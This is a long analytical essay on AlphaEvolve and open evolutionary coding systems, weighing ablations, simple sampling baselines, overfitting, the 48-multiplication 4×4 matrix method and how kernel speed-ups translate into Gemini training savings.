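AlphaEvolve can change a whole file, which matters when several parts need to change together. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, it started with a standard method for adjusting numbers step by step. Over 15 successive changes, one lineage of programs gained a different way of choosing the starting numbers, random noise to help it escape dead ends, and a penalty for values that were not whole or half numbers. A FunSearch user would have had to choose one of these parts in advance and leave the others fixed. AlphaEvolve can also work in any language, so it can edit chip designs and the low-level code that compilers produce.

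Most of FunSearch's tests had to be far shorter than the 20 minutes in the table. Testing each of the two million programs in the experiment above for 20 minutes would have taken 160 processors nearly six months. AlphaEvolve's longer tests let it work on tasks such as training a small neural network, where a test of a few seconds would give very little information.

AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples partly because it uses stronger models and its prompts include the scores of earlier programs. But comparing sample counts exaggerates the difference in how many solutions the two systems try. In many mathematical problems, each AlphaEvolve program is a search program with, for example, 1,000 seconds to improve on the best solution so far, so one sample from the language model can lead to millions of attempted solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* explains that AlphaEvolve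 uses search programs because a call to a language model takes far more compute than checking a typical solution.

This approach makes the final program harder to interpret. Early search programs tend to make large improvements to a poor solution, and later ones make small adjustments to a good one. The last program may therefore be useless without the solutions that earlier programs found. This is fine for a mathematician who only wants the final solution, but a company that wants a rule it can use every day, such as a scheduling heuristic, needs a program that works on its own.

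### What the white paper's ablations removed

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. They ran each version three times with different random seeds. For matrix multiplication, they tried the following changes one at a time:

- The model received the original program every time, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
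- The prompts themselves did not evolve.
- AlphaEvolve could change only the loss function, the part of the program that measures how far an attempt is from a correct answer.
- A single small model wrote all the code.

For kissing numbers, the researchers tested only the removal of evolution and the removal of background. Every change made the results worse, and they conclude that each component contributes significantly. They plotted how the score rises as the search uses its compute budget, but did not quantify each component's contribution.

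The evidence is useful but limited. Three runs are few for a method that depends so much on luck, since only 4 of 140 cap set runs succeeded. Both tasks are mathematical problems with exact scores, and a component that helps there might help less with a scheduling heuristic of a few lines. The version without evolution repeatedly gave the model the same starting program, so the test does not rule out that a simpler way of using earlier results would work as well.

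### The effect of a stronger model

The result for the small model is most relevant to the feedback factor, because one possible source of feedback is that a better Gemini improves the search. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve performs "increasingly better" as the underlying model improves.

The published ablation is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests, because it compares a mixture of small and large models with the small model alone. To show a steady improvement, the researchers would need to run the same search with a series of successively better models. It would also help to know how much the search improves relative to the model, since the feedback would be weak if a large improvement in Gemini improved the search only slightly.

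*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the researchers ran 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but each call cost so much less that running it many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record, for a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem about sets of points, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions.

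These two cases imply different feedback factors. On the simple problem, a better model reaches the same score with fewer calls, which saves some time but does not increase the final gain. On the harder one, it finds solutions that the cheaper model misses. A better Gemini would therefore increase later gains mainly on problems where the current model limits the search. It would add little where the evaluator is the limit or the existing program is already close to the best possible.

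Stronger models don't always give better results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that using only expensive models sometimes gave worse results than mixing in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model added variety. Assumpção and colleagues compared Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, with Google's Gemini 2.5 models on nine test problems. Qwen did better on four and Gemini on five. On one of the circle-packing problems, Qwen passed AlphaEvolve's published score after about 900 calls costing $6, while Gemini needed 400 calls costing $35.

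The FunSearch results also don't clearly show that a larger model brings no benefit. In the test with 3,003 vectors, Codey succeeded in 2 of 5 runs and StarCoder, an open model, in none. This difference could be due to chance, since two successes placed at random among ten runs would both land in the same group of five 44% of the time.

### What a user has to decide

A user first chooses whether AlphaEvolve will evolve the solution itself, a program that constructs it directly, or a program that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetrical solutions, because a short program can describe them, and that search programs suit irregular ones.

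A basic seed program was enough for most of the matrix multiplication results, but for some matrix sizes the researchers got better results after adding their own ideas. This makes it harder to tell how much of those results came from the search.

The user then decides how much of the code to open to changes. The two sets of ablations seem to disagree about how much is best. FunSearch did much worse when it had to write more of the program, but AlphaEvolve did worse when it could change only one part. The difference in models most likely explains this. Codey would often have made mistakes in code that a person had already written correctly, whereas Gemini can usually edit a long file without breaking it. A fixed skeleton also builds in a person's choice of method, which helps if the choice is good and gets in the way if it isn't. Code that has to stay correct, such as the multiplication inside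 a kernel, should remain closed in any case.

Running more threads in parallel gives faster results but costs more overall. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compared runs with between 2 and 20 processor threads. Runs with 20 threads beat the published record much sooner but made more calls to the language model, partly because threads working at the same time cannot build on results that the others have not yet produced. Fewer threads therefore make sense unless the user needs results quickly.

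The advice in the prompt can matter as much as any of these settings. In one problem, the researchers wanted to choose as few points as possible from a q × q grid so that every point in the grid had a line through it whose other points were all chosen. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grew like q log q. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without explaining how to build one, and it found several. For q around 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from about 90,000 to a million. Researchers can give such a hint only when they already know what is achievable, and someone working on a new kernel has no way of knowing how fast it could be.

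When the researchers wanted a rule that worked for problems of every size, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve only its solutions to small cases. With fewer examples, the programs seemed to rely more on general patterns. The researchers also found that it helped to work on several related problems in the same search, because a method that does well on one is often a good starting point for the others.

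### OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve

Google did not release AlphaEvolve's code, so other developers wrote their own versions. OpenEvolve appeared on 20 May 2025, six days after Google's announcement. Its launch post, *OpenEvolve* (2025), presents two examples in which the system replicated AlphaEvolve's results. OpenEvolve has the same main parts as AlphaEvolve, including islands and a MAP-Elites store, but users can read and change all of them. In a later version, users can supply their own rule for choosing the next island or for deciding when one program replaces another. For example, they can let a new program replace an old one with the same score, so that the search can keep moving among equally good programs.

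*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tries to reduce the number of samples further. It changes how the search chooses parents, to balance building on the best programs against trying less promising ones, and it rejects proposals too similar to existing programs. It also chooses between several language models with a *bandit* method, which tries every model, gives more work to those whose programs have improved the score, and occasionally returns to the others in case they have become more useful.

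CodeEvolve uses two main kinds of step. One takes a good program and shows the model its recent ancestors, which encourages small improvements in the same direction. The other writes a new prompt and hides the ancestors, which encourages a fresh approach. Both also show the model a few other programs for inspiration. When the scores stop improving, CodeEvolve takes the second kind of step more often.

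Assumpção and colleagues tested these components on the problem of packing 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Showing the model two or three inspirations beat AlphaEvolve's published score, showing it only ancestors did not, and using both worked best. This agrees with the FunSearch result that two programs in a prompt are better than one, and suggests that the model benefits from seeing approaches that differ from its starting point.

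CodeEvolve's developers also compared the three open systems on nine problems, with the same model and budget and three runs each. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. On the other eight problems, ShinkaEvolve's best solution was the worst of the three. However, CodeEvolve's developers designed the test themselves, and all three systems used only Qwen3-Coder-30B. With a single model, ShinkaEvolve could not use its method for choosing between models, which is one of its three main improvements.

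CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine problems. For packing 26 circles in a square, CodeEvolve scored 2.63598 and AlphaEvolve 2.63586, a gap of about 0.005%. Both may be close to the best possible answer, so the ranking is weak evidence of which search is better. The gap was larger on a problem about functions, where CodeEvolve scored 0.881 and AlphaEvolve 0.961 (higher is better). Google has not published the budget behind every AlphaEvolve result, so it is hard to tell whether this difference comes from a better search, better models or more computing.

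## Checking what the search contributed

When a search produces a correct program that beats the old one, the improvement is real, but the search may have contributed little to it. The winning program might contain a new idea. It might also be the old program with better constants, a method the language model reproduced from its training data, or a program that works well only on the test cases.

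Simple checks can separate these explanations. An engineer can run an ordinary tuning tool on the original program to see how much it improves when only its constants change. Asking the same model for a program many times, without showing it any earlier results, shows what it can do without the search. Scoring the final program on a held-out set shows *overfitting*, which means doing well on the cases used in the search but not on new ones.

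Suppose a kernel takes 100 milliseconds, and the search finds a version that takes 80 on the inputs used during the search and 82 on new ones. On the same new inputs, the original with tuned constants takes 88, and the best of 1,000 independent answers from the model takes 84. The search then contributed the 2 milliseconds between 84 and 82, rather than the 20 between 100 and 80.

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from researchers who ran open systems similar to AlphaEvolve.

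### What the edits do

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 complete searches and examined the changes inside them. They used four open systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA (in which the model learns from written lessons about earlier attempts) and EvoX (which adapts its search strategy during the run). Each search lasted 100 rounds, and five language models wrote 10,672 different programs in total. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems like AlphaEvolve's, such as packing circles. The other ten came from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests for writing good heuristics for hard optimisation problems.

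The researchers used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. To check it, one researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed exactly on 74.5% of them.

The most common type of change was to the program's constants. In one search, for example, the model lowered a number that controls how quickly the program settles on a solution, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. In the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and contained 70% more numbers.

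Other types of edit were more likely to raise the score. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that an edit of one type helps with the odds for other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that added or removed an outside software library, 1.61 for edits that made the code do the same work faster, and 1.55 for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, edits with a ratio of 1.55 would raise it about 28% of the time, and edits with a ratio of 3.58 about 47%.

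The figure for libraries is the least certain. It rests on only 104 edits, and library edits were the one type that the sorting model failed to label reliably. Edits that add a library also tend to make other changes. In the researchers' clearest example, one edit introduced two optimisation libraries and replaced the whole algorithm, so the libraries may not be what helped.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the searches spent most of their effort on types of edit that were not the most useful. This seems right on average, but tuning constants still helped. Changes to constants were 1.32 times as common among the edits that set a new best score as among all edits. Since many improvements came from tuning, the next question is whether a language model is a sensible tool for it.

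### Repeated work and flat stretches

Much of each search did not lead to its best program. The researchers traced each winning program back through its parents to the starting program and found a median of six steps for the mathematical tasks and four for the contests, out of about 100 programs per search. The typical contest search reached its best score about halfway through its budget, and the typical mathematical search about three-quarters of the way through.

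The short chains make the search look slightly more wasteful than it is, because a program can help the winning program without being its parent if the model saw it in a prompt as an inspiration. Also, nobody knows in advance which branches will fail.

The searches also repeated themselves. In the median search, about 30% of the lines the model added matched lines that an earlier edit in the same chain had deleted. The constant 0.99992 in the example above came back after five rounds, disappeared again four rounds later, and returned five rounds after that. In 118 of the 121 searches, repetition became more frequent as the search went on. According to an appendix, the 30% figure also counts lines that returned with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies may be lower.

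How often deleted lines return with new numbers depends partly on how the system asks for changes. On one contest problem, such lines made up 20% of the changed lines when the model wrote edits, but 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. AlphaEvolve normally asks for edits, so it could have the same weakness, although nobody outside Google can check.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much a breakthrough depends on luck. For each of 36 moments when a search had set a new best score, they sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran and typically reached 76% of the original program's score, but almost none were identical to it. The researchers regard the gain as broadly reproducible. That may be too generous, because 76% of the new score could be lower than the score before the breakthrough. For example, if a breakthrough raised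 the score from 90 to 100, a repeat that scored 76 would be worse than the earlier program.

### Tuning an earlier program

To separate the effect of new program structure from that of better constants, the researchers took 36 programs from the middle of their searches and tuned only the constants. A language model chose which constants to tune, typically six, and suggested a range for each. *Bayesian optimisation*, a standard method, then tried 24 combinations. It starts with random settings, estimates from the results how the score depends on each constant, and uses that estimate to choose what to try next.

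Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs and left 8 unchanged. For the other 6, none of the 24 combinations was as good as the original. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the whole search, and 13 did as well or better. The largest difference was on a problem about placing points in a triangle, where the full search reached 0.521 and tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886.

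This is good evidence that tuning, which takes less compute, could do most of the work of the late stages of a mathematical search. It is not evidence that tuning could replace the whole search, because the search had written the programs that the researchers tuned. Testing that would have required tuning the starting program. A sensible user would stop the search earlier and tune the most promising programs.

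Every term in Google's data-centre formula, −(c + m + m/c + c/m), has a weight of 1, so the formula's advantage can't come from finely tuned constants. The heuristic for the Gemini kernel, however, chooses tile sizes, which are numbers, so an ordinary tuning tool might have found much of the same gain. Novikov and colleagues would need to publish a comparison with such a tool to show how much of the 1% saving in training time required AlphaEvolve.

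### Simpler ways to use the same model

Besides constants, another possible explanation for a search's success is that the model is good at the task and gets many attempts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using two methods that leave out most components of evolutionary search.

Independent sampling repeatedly sends the model the same request and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, and each request for the next 20 includes three chosen at random from those that ran. It starts over after ten rounds. Both methods use scores only to choose the best program at the end.

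The main test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. The researchers also used ten ALE-Bench contests and ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. On the Kaggle competitions, they compared the baselines with AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions.

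| Task | Budget | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | Better on 2, equal on 2 | Better on 4, equal on 2 |
| 10 programming contests | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | Better on 8 | Better on 8 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | Better on 2 | Better on 6 |

Most of the margins on the mathematical problems were small. On the first autocorrelation problem, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, sequential sampling reached 1.519 and ShinkaEvolve 1.522 (lower is better). For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, far more than any of these $20 methods, but it is impossible to tell whether its advantage came from its search, its budget or the expert advice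 behind its prompt.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could explain some of the results. But they adjusted its settings to make it more competitive, and one of its developers helped with the runs, so poor configuration is an unlikely explanation.

Gideoni and colleagues found that the prompt and the statement of the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. ShinkaEvolve matched its published score in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The baselines did slightly worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with a plain one. Scores on the same problem are therefore not comparable between systems that use different prompts.

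Their most striking result concerns the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform (its description as a mixture of waves) can both be confined. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached the same value. The researchers then let the candidate functions have more terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation, which people designed, lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original searches had.

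### What evolution adds

Evolution did help in some tests. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both did worse in their developers' own tests when the model never saw its earlier programs. The results of Gideoni and colleagues partly support this. ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine mathematical problems and lost on two. On the ten Kaggle competitions, AIDE beat independent sampling on eight and sequential sampling beat it on seven.

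Earlier results seem to help most when a task takes several steps. In the Kaggle competitions, the model's first program almost never ran, because the task description left out small details of the data. The researchers had to add a debugging step to both baselines before the baselines could compete.

The evidence is much weaker for more elaborate machinery, such as islands or careful rules for choosing parents. Sequential sampling has no such machinery and did about as well as the systems that have it. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines are a simple form of code evolution. Their comparison therefore supports showing the model its earlier work, but gives little reason to think that complicated ways of selecting that work are worth the effort.

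The programming contests are an exception, since independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Each method could write only 50 programs, so a search that started in a poor direction had few attempts left to recover, and ShinkaEvolve sometimes edited programs instead of rewriting them.

It is less clear whether this holds with a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect it to, and cite a separate study of mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But Google's searches can use up to about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. When a test uses that much compute, a selection method that needed half as many candidates would be very valuable even if it only matched the final score. When Gideoni and colleagues counted programs tested instead of dollars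 spent, the baselines did only slightly worse, which is some evidence that ShinkaEvolve's more complex method doesn't save many tests either.

### Scores that don't hold up

The loopholes in scoring functions described earlier produce wrong scores. Overfitting is harder to notice because the score is right for the tested cases.

Each ALE-Bench contest has public tests, which the searches used, and private tests for the final judging, so it is easy to measure whether gains on the public tests carry over. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 searches on the private tests. In nine of them, the public score had risen but the private score had fallen. About a third improved on both, and the rest did not change on the private tests. Six of the nine losses were below 70 rating points, but the other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995. On one contest, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their public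 scores, but on the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

The researchers write that two of the four systems overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three exceeded that level. With six to nine problems per system, the ranking means little in any case.

Random variation in the score can have the same effect. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for *scaffolds*, programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches scored each scaffold three times on the 30 questions of a 2024 American school mathematics competition. When the researchers tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions, accuracy dropped by more than 10%. Hand-written scaffolds, which asked the model five or ten times and took the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat every scaffold the searches had found.

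By a rough calculation, the researchers' figures imply that the measured accuracy of such a scaffold typically varies by about 2 percentage points from one test to the next. If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds, the one with the highest score will look about 5 points better than it really is. Trying more candidates increases this overestimate, because there are more chances for one to get a lucky score.

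When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's beat the one from independent sampling in 49% of comparisons, so there was no real difference. They recommend testing in stages, with a longer second test for the top 20%. With staged testing and a fairer way of comparing noisy scores, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as asking the model ten times and taking a vote, which is a reasonable result, though a person could have written that scaffold in a few minutes.

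### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues describe the reduction to 48 as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

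Saving one multiplication in 49 is useful mainly because a program can do it repeatedly. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, it can divide each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, use the method on the blocks, and then divide each block in the same way. After five levels, this takes about 255 million multiplications (48⁵) instead of 282 million (49⁵), about 10% fewer.

A method is usable recursively only if it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. This rules out any method that relies on ab being equal to ba, because the order matters for matrices. Without this requirement, 48 multiplications would not be a record. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 based on this identity:

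x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, this takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 2 for each of the 16 entries, or 48 in total. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970. But multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂ where the answer should have x₂y₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for matrix blocks, so neither method works recursively.

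AlphaEvolve's method does work recursively, but it is "complex-valued", meaning its steps can involve complex numbers, which include multiples of i, the square root of −1, even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Davis (2025) pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that this undermines the saving, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. He calculated that the total for real matrices would be between 50, if only one of the 48 multiplications was complex, and 144, if all of them were.

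Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) answered this objection the same month in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of coordinates that removes every complex number from AlphaEvolve's method and cancels out in the final answer. The resulting method still takes 48 multiplications and works in any number system that allows division by 2. Systems where 1 + 1 = 0 don't allow it, but an earlier recursive method already needed only 47 multiplications there.

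AlphaEvolve was also not clearly the first to reach 48 multiplications. Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result with complex numbers in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) note in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* that Kaporin's solution cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's solution was therefore more useful, but a specialist had come very close to it with a conventional numerical method.

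The practical value depends on all the operations, not only the multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, mostly additions. For a single pair of 4×4 matrices, the usual method takes fewer than half as many operations, with 64 multiplications and 48 additions.

Used recursively on matrices with n rows, this version takes about 7.375n^2.792 operations, while a streamlined form of Strassen's method takes about 6n^2.807. This version therefore needs fewer operations only when n is above roughly one million, and a matrix of that size has about a trillion entries. Real programs switch to the usual method for small blocks, so the actual break-even point would depend on the hardware.

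Accuracy may be a better reason to use the method. Computers round their results, and methods that save multiplications often accumulate larger rounding errors. In a 2026 paper, Dumas and colleagues started from AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method and adjusted it to reduce these errors. On the measure they prefer, their bound on the error grows in proportion to n^2.335, compared with n^2.577 for their most accurate version of Strassen's method. They believe the adjusted method is the most accurate known method that needs fewer than n³ operations.

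None of this explains the 1% saving in Gemini's training time, which came from the tiling heuristic.

### The record on open problems

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Davis counts 13 improved problems, seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. He was impressed by the range, because FunSearch had been applied to only four problems. But he criticised Google for publishing only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record. An outsider could not tell, for instance, whether the researchers tried the kissing number problem only in 11 dimensions or in several dimensions and reported the one that improved.

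AlphaEvolve's improvements were usually small. Gideoni and colleagues list the best known values before and after AlphaEvolve for the nine problems they studied. Lower is better for four of them (the first autocorrelation, uncertainty inequality, 16-point and Erdős problems).

| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 1.4% |
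| Sums and differences of sets | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 0.3% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 0.07% |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.06% |
| Distances between 16 points | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 0.006% |
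| Erdős minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.0008% |

The median improvement is about 0.2%. A small percentage can matter in mathematics, where a tiny step sometimes requires a new idea, and Davis acknowledges that much smaller gains have excited mathematicians. The size of a gain is therefore weak evidence of whether it matters, and it helps to look at what anyone learned from the new solution. The previous kissing number record of 592 appeared in a single paragraph of Mikhail Ganzhinov's 26-page study of symmetrical arrangements. Davis suspects that this kind of theory will lead to more discoveries than one extra sphere from a computer search.

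Some of the records have already been beaten. On the uncertainty inequality, the new formulation lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and sequential sampling 2.63590, both with a budget of $20. All three methods also reached 12.88923 for the 16 points, although the researchers' own rule for comparing scores would count that as a tie. Sequential sampling also matched AlphaEvolve's 0.0365 for the smallest triangle. A simple method can now match these results for $20, which suggests that several of them needed a capable model and a good evaluator more than an elaborate search.

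*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems and addresses much of Davis's complaint by reporting the cases where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. As before, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most problems and improved on it for several. The researchers concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. They see scale as the main advantage, since a small team can attempt dozens of problems without finding an expert for each.

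The follow-up study contains better evidence than the table above that the search found new ideas rather than just retuned constants. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, later wrote two more papers inspired by AlphaEvolve's constructions, one of them on the problem about choosing points from a grid.

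## Converting a faster part into a faster whole

Because of Amdahl's law, a search can find a much faster program and still make little difference to the job it belongs to. For most of AlphaEvolve's engineering results, Google has published a figure for the part or the whole but not both, with the exception of the kernel for training Gemini.

### The Gemini kernel

An AI chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so it keeps the numbers it is working on in a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Large matrices don't fit there, so the kernel cuts each matrix into rectangular tiles, loads a tile from each, multiplies the two tiles, adds the result to a running total and moves on to the next pair.

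Suppose each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. With tiles of 1,024 by 1,024, the kernel multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of tiles. If it fetches both tiles every time, it moves about 134 million numbers. With tiles of 512 by 512, it multiplies 512 pairs and moves about 268 million numbers, although the arithmetic is the same. Larger tiles reduce data movement until they no longer fit in the fast memory. At 2,048 by 2,048, two input tiles and one output tile contain about 12.6 million numbers, which might not fit.

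The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrices. If they had 4,100 rows and columns, tiles of 1,024 would leave a strip 4 numbers wide at the edge. A kernel that filled the last tiles with zeros would multiply 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 pairs of tiles instead of 64. Novikov and colleagues list further complications, such as the memory that neighbouring operations need and the extra operations that the compiler merges into the kernel.

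Google's engineers could choose tiles in two ways. A tuning tool could try many sizes, but researchers had to interrupt their work to rerun it whenever a shape changed. An expert could instead write a heuristic that covered every shape, but this took a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the chip. Google already had an expert's heuristic for this kernel, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

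Timing the candidates on real TPUs avoided the main weakness of the data-centre evaluator, which depended on a simulator. Google automatically collected test shapes from the kernel's users, gave the search half of the shapes and held out the rest. Both halves came from the kernel's users at the time, so the held-out half can't show whether the heuristic will suit a future model.

The winning heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert's version and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether the 23% comes from the held-out shapes, the search shapes or both.

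### What the two figures imply

By Amdahl's law, the saving is p(1 − 1/s), where p is the kernel's share of the training time and s is how many times as fast it became. Since Google gives the saving and the speed-up, the share follows. A "23% speedup" could mean either of two things:

- If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its time falls by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%, and p = 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3%.
- If the kernel takes 23% less time, p = 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%.

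Either way, the kernel took about a twentieth of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved at most 5.3%. Each further speed-up of the same size would also save less. On the first reading, the faster kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter run, so another 23% speed-up would save 0.8%, and the next 0.7%.

These shares are approximate because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be between 2% and 8%.

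The average could also hide variation between shapes. Suppose the kernel handles two shapes, one that accounts for 90% of its time and now takes 10% less, and another that accounts for the remaining 10% and now takes 36% less. The simple average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 12.6%. A 1% overall saving would then imply that the kernel accounted for 7.9% of the original total time. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether they weighted the average by how often each shape occurs.

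Amdahl's law also assumes that the kernel's running time doesn't overlap with other work. If the chips exchange data while the kernel runs, a faster kernel may only leave them waiting for the data. The kernel's true share of the running time would then be higher than the formula suggests.

None of this makes the 1% implausible. Training repeats nearly the same step many times, so Google could have compared the heuristics by timing a few hundred steps with each. But the white paper only calls the 1% "corresponding" to the kernel's gain, so it's unclear whether Google timed training or calculated the saving from the kernel's share of training time.

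### The TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve's second contribution to AI hardware was a change to an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. It started from a highly optimised description of the circuit in Verilog, the standard language for designing chips, and found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. For example, a sum that never exceeds 200 fits in 8 bits, so a circuit that uses 10 wastes area and power.

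Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, so the first step of the audit fails. The second step is to ask what would have happened without AlphaEvolve. Synthesis tools, which turn engineers' Verilog into a detailed circuit, found the same saving independently. The finished chip would therefore have been just as good without the search, which contributed roughly nothing to its performance.

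AlphaEvolve may still have saved time, because it found the change earlier in the design process and wrote it in a language that hardware engineers read. Chip design often takes years, so finding problems early could be valuable. Novikov and colleagues suggest that the approach might shorten the process, but they do not report any time saved.

Google DeepMind's one-year report made larger claims a year later. In it, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit design that went into the next generation of TPUs. This doesn't sound like the simple rewrite of 2025, but the report does not identify the circuit, measure its benefit or say whether other tools would have found it. The report also calls AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. This suggests that Google's engineers find it useful, but it is weaker evidence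 of how much it improves the chips.

### The attention kernel

Attention is the operation a language model uses to work out which earlier words matter for the next one. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed it up for one important model that the company runs on GPUs. The search edited code that the compiler had already optimised, making the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

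Even the combined gain for this software is uncertain, because Novikov and colleagues do not say how its running time divides between the kernel and the surrounding code. The cut in total time lies between 13%, if the surrounding code (sped up by 15%) took all the time, and 24%, if the kernel (sped up by 32%) did.

Calculating the time saved for the whole model also requires the share of its running time that this software takes, which Google has not published either. If that share were 30%, the whole model would take 4% to 7% less time. Novikov and colleagues say that Google put the tiling heuristic into use, but they don't say this about the new code.

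The result concerns *inference*, running a trained model, so it did not shorten Gemini's training. Faster inference can still help AI development, since a search like AlphaEvolve calls a language model thousands of times. But if the evaluator uses most of the compute, faster calls will hardly reduce the total.

### From percentages to days

A 1% saving is easier to judge next to the normal pace of progress. If some quantity grows by a factor of r each year, it grows by a factor of r^t in t years. A one-off gain by a factor of g is therefore worth the time t at which r^t = g, which is

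t = ln g / ln r.

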